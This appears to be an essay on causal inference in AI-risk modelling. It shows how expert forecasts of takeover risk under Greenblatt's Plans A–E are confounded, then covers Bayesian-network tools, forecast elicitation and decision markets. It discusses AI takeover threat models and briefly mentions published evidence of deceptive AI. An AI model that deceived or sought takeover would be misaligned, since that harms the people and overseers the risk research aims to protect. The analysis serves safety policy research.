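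The ranking of causes also depends on assumed numbers. Gan asks how much of the gap between 75% and 6% comes from the contest for the prize, and how much from each company ignoring the danger it creates for the others. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, and removing it second closes 39%. The average (the contest's Shapley value) is 65%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and ignoring the danger to others becomes the larger cause. Changing the productivity of safety research has much less effect. When Gan varies it from three-quarters to twice its original level, removing the contest first still closes 91–92% of the gap.

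The treaty simulator has the same weakness. Forcing the treaty helps more than forcing the programme because the simulator's author set the treaty to cut the risk by 40% and the programme by 20%. A modeller who can't justify such numbers can at least report where the ranking changes. With everything else the same, the treaty ranks first if it cuts the risk by more than about 20%, so a critic who thinks the true figure is 30% would still put the treaty first.

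## Conditional forecasts as inputs, from Greenblatt's plans to decision markets

When no data exist for a mechanism, modellers often ask an expert for the numbers. The expert usually answers the question "how likely is Y, given X?", and the answer may reflect everything else that X would suggest about the world. A simulator built from such answers can give a confounded result even when the modeller correctly intervenes on the lever.

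### What political will is worth

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts possible futures by how hard people try to prevent an AI takeover. Greenblatt is chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

| Plan | Situation |
|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation allows about ten years of safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work |
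| C | The leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety |
| D | A small team inside a company gets limited computing power and little support |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort |

Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. His estimate for Plan D, which is roughly today's world, is 45%.

These numbers are most naturally read as forecasts of how dangerous each situation would be if we found ourselves in it. Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, although Plan A is much safer. But people also use the numbers to estimate the effect of moving from one plan to another. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie (2026), who runs the AI safety think tank CeSIA, cites them as an attempt to quantify "what political will buys". He calculates that moving from Plan D to Plan A would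 cut the risk by about 84% and attributes most of that to political will, partly because it gives researchers more time for technical work. He uses this to argue that the field should shift effort from research to advocacy.

Greenblatt replied in the comments that he now thought "the decrease in risk would be significantly smaller", depending heavily on implementation quality and the exact political will. He did not object to reading the gap as an effect. Segerie then added Greenblatt's newer risk figure for Plan A, about 19%, which implies a 58% reduction in risk, and noted that the original 84% reduction would require a near-ideal version of the plan.

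### Common causes and their direction

For the forecasts to equal effects, worlds that get Plan A must otherwise be as dangerous as worlds that get Plan D. Several common causes could make them differ:

| Common cause | Chance of Plan A | Risk apart from the plan | The gap between forecasts, read as an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible incidents that reflect hard alignment | Higher | Higher | Too small |
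| Slow AI progress, which leaves time to negotiate | Higher | Lower | Too large |
| Competent institutions | Higher | Lower | Too large |
| Good relations between the US and China | Higher | Lower | Too large |

The first row is confounding by indication, as when a treaty follows an alarm. Its size depends on how strongly governments react to incidents, which people who follow AI policy disagree about. Segerie recalls that many safety researchers had expected evidence of deceptive AI to be an "absolute shut-it-down moment", but when Anthropic published such evidence, experts argued over whether it counted. He also found that the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model made ministers' staff more receptive to concerns about cybersecurity but not about loss of control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is more impressed by the American response to Mythos, which he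 thinks would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. If Segerie is right, incidents confound the forecasts less than Mowshowitz's view would imply.

Slow progress could instead make governments complacent. Plan A would then be more common in worlds with fast progress, and the forecasts would understate the plan's effect.

The effect of a plan is hard to separate from the competence of the government carrying it out. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a deal between the US and China, the US makes only good choices. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, says that the US is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave realistically. An estimate of the risk in that scenario therefore reflects both the deal and an unusually capable government.

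Segerie suggests that the quality of implementation depends largely on the depth of political will behind it. If so, the effect of political will should include the benefit of the competence it produces, but not the benefit of competence a government had before it took AI risk seriously. A modeller therefore needs two variables, one for how capable institutions are beforehand and one for how well they carry out the plan.

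### Two simulators with the same forecasts

Even if Greenblatt's original figures were perfect forecasts, they would not determine the effect of Plan A. Consider two simulators that contain only Plans A and D, with made-up numbers. In one, the common cause is competent government:

| | Competent government | Other government |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all runs | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of Plan A | 36% | 1% |
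| Risk under Plan A | 5% | 25% |
| Risk under Plan D | 14% | 50% |

In the other, the common cause is the difficulty of alignment, which produces alarms that make a deal more likely:

| | Alignment hard | Alignment easy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all runs | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of Plan A | 16% | 4% |
| Risk under Plan A | 8.5% | 1% |
| Risk under Plan D | 85% | 10% |

Filtering either simulator for runs with Plan A gives a risk of 7%, and filtering for Plan D gives 45%. Forcing gives different answers:

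| Simulator | Risk with Plan A forced | Risk with Plan D forced | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent government | 21.0% | 42.8% | 21.8 points |
| Difficulty of alignment | 4.8% | 47.5% | 42.8 points |

The forecasts differ by 38 points. If competence is the common cause, more than 40% of that gap comes from the kind of government that adopts Plan A rather than from the plan. If alarms are the common cause, the gap understates the plan's benefit.

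Advocates can only make Plan A more likely and, as with the two diplomatic campaigns for the treaty, the benefit depends on where they succeed. In the first simulator, a campaign that raises the overall chance of Plan A by one percentage point lowers the risk by 0.09 points if it persuades only competent governments and by 0.25 points if it persuades only the others, because competent governments manage fairly well without the plan. Segerie's case for advocacy therefore needs estimates of what Plan A achieves, how much advocacy changes its chance, and in which worlds. His evidence on persuasion is mixed. One person at the campaign group ControlAI got parliamentary hearings on superintelligence in Canada, but in a study of ten-minute doorstep conversations, attitudes shifted by an average of only 0.08 standard deviations.

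### How a forecast becomes a mechanism

Suppose a modeller builds a simulator directly from the two forecasts:

```
plan     = "A" if u_P < 0.08 else "D"
risk     = {"A": 0.07, "D": 0.45}[plan]
takeover = u_K < risk
```

Only a random draw determines the plan in this program, so filtering and forcing both give a reduction of 38 points. Their agreement doesn't show that the plan causes the whole reduction, because the two forecasts used as inputs are already confounded. The expert imagined a competent government when answering the question about Plan A, so the program counts the benefits of that competence as benefits of the plan.

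Adding a line for competence doesn't help unless the modeller also replaces the risk figures. If competence affects the chance of Plan A but the risk line still depends only on the plan, forcing the plan still gives 38 points. The risk line needs a separate figure for each combination of plan and competence, so the modeller has to ask the expert four questions about risk instead of two. The remedy for SaferAI's simulations was to draw each factor from a different expert, but that can't separate assumptions that one expert has combined in a single answer.

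The problem grows when software collects the conditionals. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents AMTAIR, a system that turns written arguments about AI risk into Bayesian networks. It continues the MTAIR project, whose modellers built their simulation by hand. The thesis's design chapter, *AMTAIR*, describes five stages in which the system cleans the documents, uses language models to extract the arguments, prepares them for mathematical treatment, builds a network with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable, and displays the result. The thesis's opening example is Carlsmith's argument, which has a chain of conditional premises.

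Meyer's roadmap, *From Prototype to Platform*, lists "intervention testing" as a feature that a policymaker would need. Forcing a variable in the finished network is simple, but it removes only the confounding that the network represents as arrows. An essay that gives a 7% risk "under Plan A" also rarely specifies whether the number is a forecast for worlds where Plan A happens or an estimate of the plan's effect, and a language model that copies the number into a table can't recover that distinction.

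The thesis's *Discussion* chapter proposes several remedies for factors with hidden common causes. One is to add the common cause as a variable, such as "AI research culture", which might influence both progress in capabilities and investment in safety. This can fix a forced query, provided the modeller also obtains new probabilities for every variable that the common cause affects. Copulas, another remedy, can't fix it alone, for the same reason as in SaferAI's models. The chapter also suggests computing bounds under different assumptions, or running several models with different structures. The two simulators above are a small example of the last approach.

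### Asking for the effect

A modeller who wants an effect should ask for one. A typical forecasting question might be:

> If the US and China sign an agreement to slow AI development by 2029, how likely is an AI takeover by 2045?

An expert who hears it will reasonably wonder what made the two countries sign. The question can supply a reason that has nothing to do with the risk:

> Take the world as you expect it to be at the start of 2029. Suppose one negotiator changes their mind at the last minute, for reasons unrelated to AI or to how well either country is governed, and both countries sign as a result. Everything before that moment is as you would otherwise expect, and everything after it may change in response. How likely is a takeover by 2045? How likely is it if the negotiator doesn't change their mind and the countries don't sign?

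The last part of the scenario matters because the expert should account for the agreement's consequences, such as slower research or secret projects. An expert asked what would happen with "everything else equal" might hold those consequences fixed and so leave out part of the agreement's effect.

Some experts will find the negotiator too artificial. The modeller can instead describe the common causes and vary only the lever:

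> Suppose a serious AI incident has occurred and both governments are about as competent as they are today. How likely is a takeover if they sign, and how likely is it if they don't?

The modeller repeats this for other backgrounds and averages the answers, weighting each background by its share of all worlds. This is back-door adjustment with an expert's answers in place of saved runs. It requires more questions, but experts who disagree about the total can see whether they differ over governments or over the agreement.

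The modeller can check whether an expert has treated the lever as evidence by asking how likely it is that governments are competent, and then asking again on the assumption that they have signed. An expert whose beliefs match the first simulator above would answer 20% and then 90%. The modeller shouldn't then use that expert's forecast as an estimate of the lever's effect.

The question also has to define the lever. "Plan A happens" could mean that countries sign an agreement or that they keep to it for ten years. Friedman (2026) reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario's own analysis gives a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. As a rough illustration, if Greenblatt's 7% applies when the agreement lasts and the risk returns to 45% when it doesn't, signing would leave a risk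 of about 25%. Friedman mainly objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy depends on. This is a fair objection to using the scenario as a forecast. Forcing assumes the change deliberately, but the modeller then has to force only the part that someone could bring about.

A failed agreement could also be worse than none. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the objection that computing power would accumulate during a slowdown like "dry tinder". If the deal then broke down, AI could improve explosively even in a world where it would otherwise have advanced gradually. The post expresses doubt that speed is a major cause of the risk. But if the objection is right, the effect of Plan A depends on how fast AI would have advanced without it. Governments would probably sign mainly where an explosion looked imminent, so an expert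 who imagined those worlds would overlook the harm that the agreement might do elsewhere. Forcing Plan A in every run of the simulator would include that harm in the estimate.

### The dispute over decision markets

The same problem arises when people use markets to choose policies. In a decision market, traders bet on an outcome under each option, and the organisers cancel the bets on options that aren't chosen. For example, one contract might pay $1 if governments sign a treaty and a catastrophe follows, with all money returned if they don't sign. Another might cover the case without a treaty. The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a form of government in which voters choose the goals and decision markets determine the policies.

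The blogger Dynomight and other critics object that these prices are conditional probabilities rather than causal effects. One of Dynomight's examples is a market on Tesla's share price if the board fires Elon Musk. A board is more likely to fire its chief executive when the company is in trouble, so a low price might reflect the trouble rather than the firing. Traders who understand this still have to account for the trouble in their bets, because they get paid only if the board fires him.

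Hanson replies that the distortion arises only if the decision-makers know something relevant that the traders don't. If traders have the same information just before the decision, they learn nothing new from the decision. He recommends letting insiders trade and making the time of the decision clear in advance, so that the final prices reflect what insiders know.

The treaty simulator supports both sides. Suppose that traders know all its probabilities and can see incidents, but nobody outside government knows how hard alignment is:

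| When traders bet | Price with treaty | Price without | Apparent reduction | True reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows whether an incident will occur | 20.1% | 20.1% | 0.0 points | 9.9 points |
| After an incident, when governments know only what traders know | 22.1% | 36.9% | 14.8 points | 14.8 points |
| After an incident, when governments also have private advice | 25.4% | 28.8% | 3.4 points | 14.8 points |

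The early market makes the treaty look worthless. The later market is exactly right, as Hanson argues, because the incident is public and governments otherwise decide at random. In the last row, scientists have privately told governments how hard alignment is, and governments sign with probability 0.7 if it is hard and 0.2 if it is easy. They sign as often as before, but a signature is now evidence of what the scientists told them, and the prices no longer reflect most of the treaty's benefit. This row may be the most realistic for AI policy, because security agencies and AI companies have a lot of private information.

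Both critics and defenders of these markets have discussed making some decisions at random. If governments decide 5% of cases by coin flip, and the organisers cancel every bet in the other 95%, the signature carries no information and the prices show the full 14.8-point reduction. If the organisers keep all the bets, the coin flips remove little of the bias. In the example with private advice, the apparent reduction would rise only from 3.4 points to 4.1.

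The drawback is that traders would tie up their money in bets that organisers usually cancel, and no government is likely to decide at random whether to sign a treaty. Random choice is more practical for small, frequent decisions. A funder could hold a lottery among safety projects that it considers about equally good. This would produce unbiased prices and also help the funder measure what its funding achieved.

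### Checking the arrows

Traders in a randomised market bet on what will happen in the world. When a simulator is run with a lever forced to a chosen value, the result is exact only for the code. Evidence that the program's causal arrows and the expert's figures are right has to come from outside the simulator.

Where possible, randomised decisions give the best evidence, because they test an effect directly. A regulator with too few inspectors could choose at random which data centres to inspect first and compare how often each group breaks the rules. That would test one mechanism in the simulator, the link from inspection to compliance, without randomising a treaty.

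A modeller can also test other links against records of past events, though with more caution. According to Segerie, about 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed AGI (AI that matches humans in general ability) or loss of control, and that number has doubled roughly every five and a half months. If incidents create political will, the number should jump after a serious one. Steady growth would suggest that something else, such as better AI, is driving it. Alexander points to arms control as evidence on how long a deal might last. The START treaties between the US and Russia limited nuclear weapons for decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. These cases are also confounded, because countries tend to sign such treaties when relations between them are already improving.

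A causal diagram also implies that some variables should be unrelated. In the treaty simulator, governments with the same incident history sign at the same rate whether alignment is hard or easy. If archives later showed that private warnings from scientists had influenced signatures, the diagram would be missing an arrow. Passing such a test would not prove the diagram right, because different diagrams can imply the same pattern.

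Some safety measures produce evidence of this kind as a side effect. Segerie argues that incident reporting and outside evaluations would show whether existing precautions are enough, and that companies won't volunteer such data unless the law requires it. He also wants safety advocates to publish their predictions in advance. A modeller could do the same with a forced run by publishing what it predicts a new reporting law will change within a year, then testing the prediction by comparing the place that passed the law with a similar place that has no such law.

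There is no historical record of the final link, from political will to takeover, and nobody can run an experiment on it. But a modeller can rank the levers under each set of causal arrows that well-informed people defend. Plan A lowers the risk in both simulators built to match Greenblatt's original forecasts, by about 22 points in one and 43 in the other. A rival policy that lowered it by 30 points in both would rank above Plan A in the first and below it in the second. Research on what leads governments to adopt a plan like Plan A could therefore settle the choice between the two policies.
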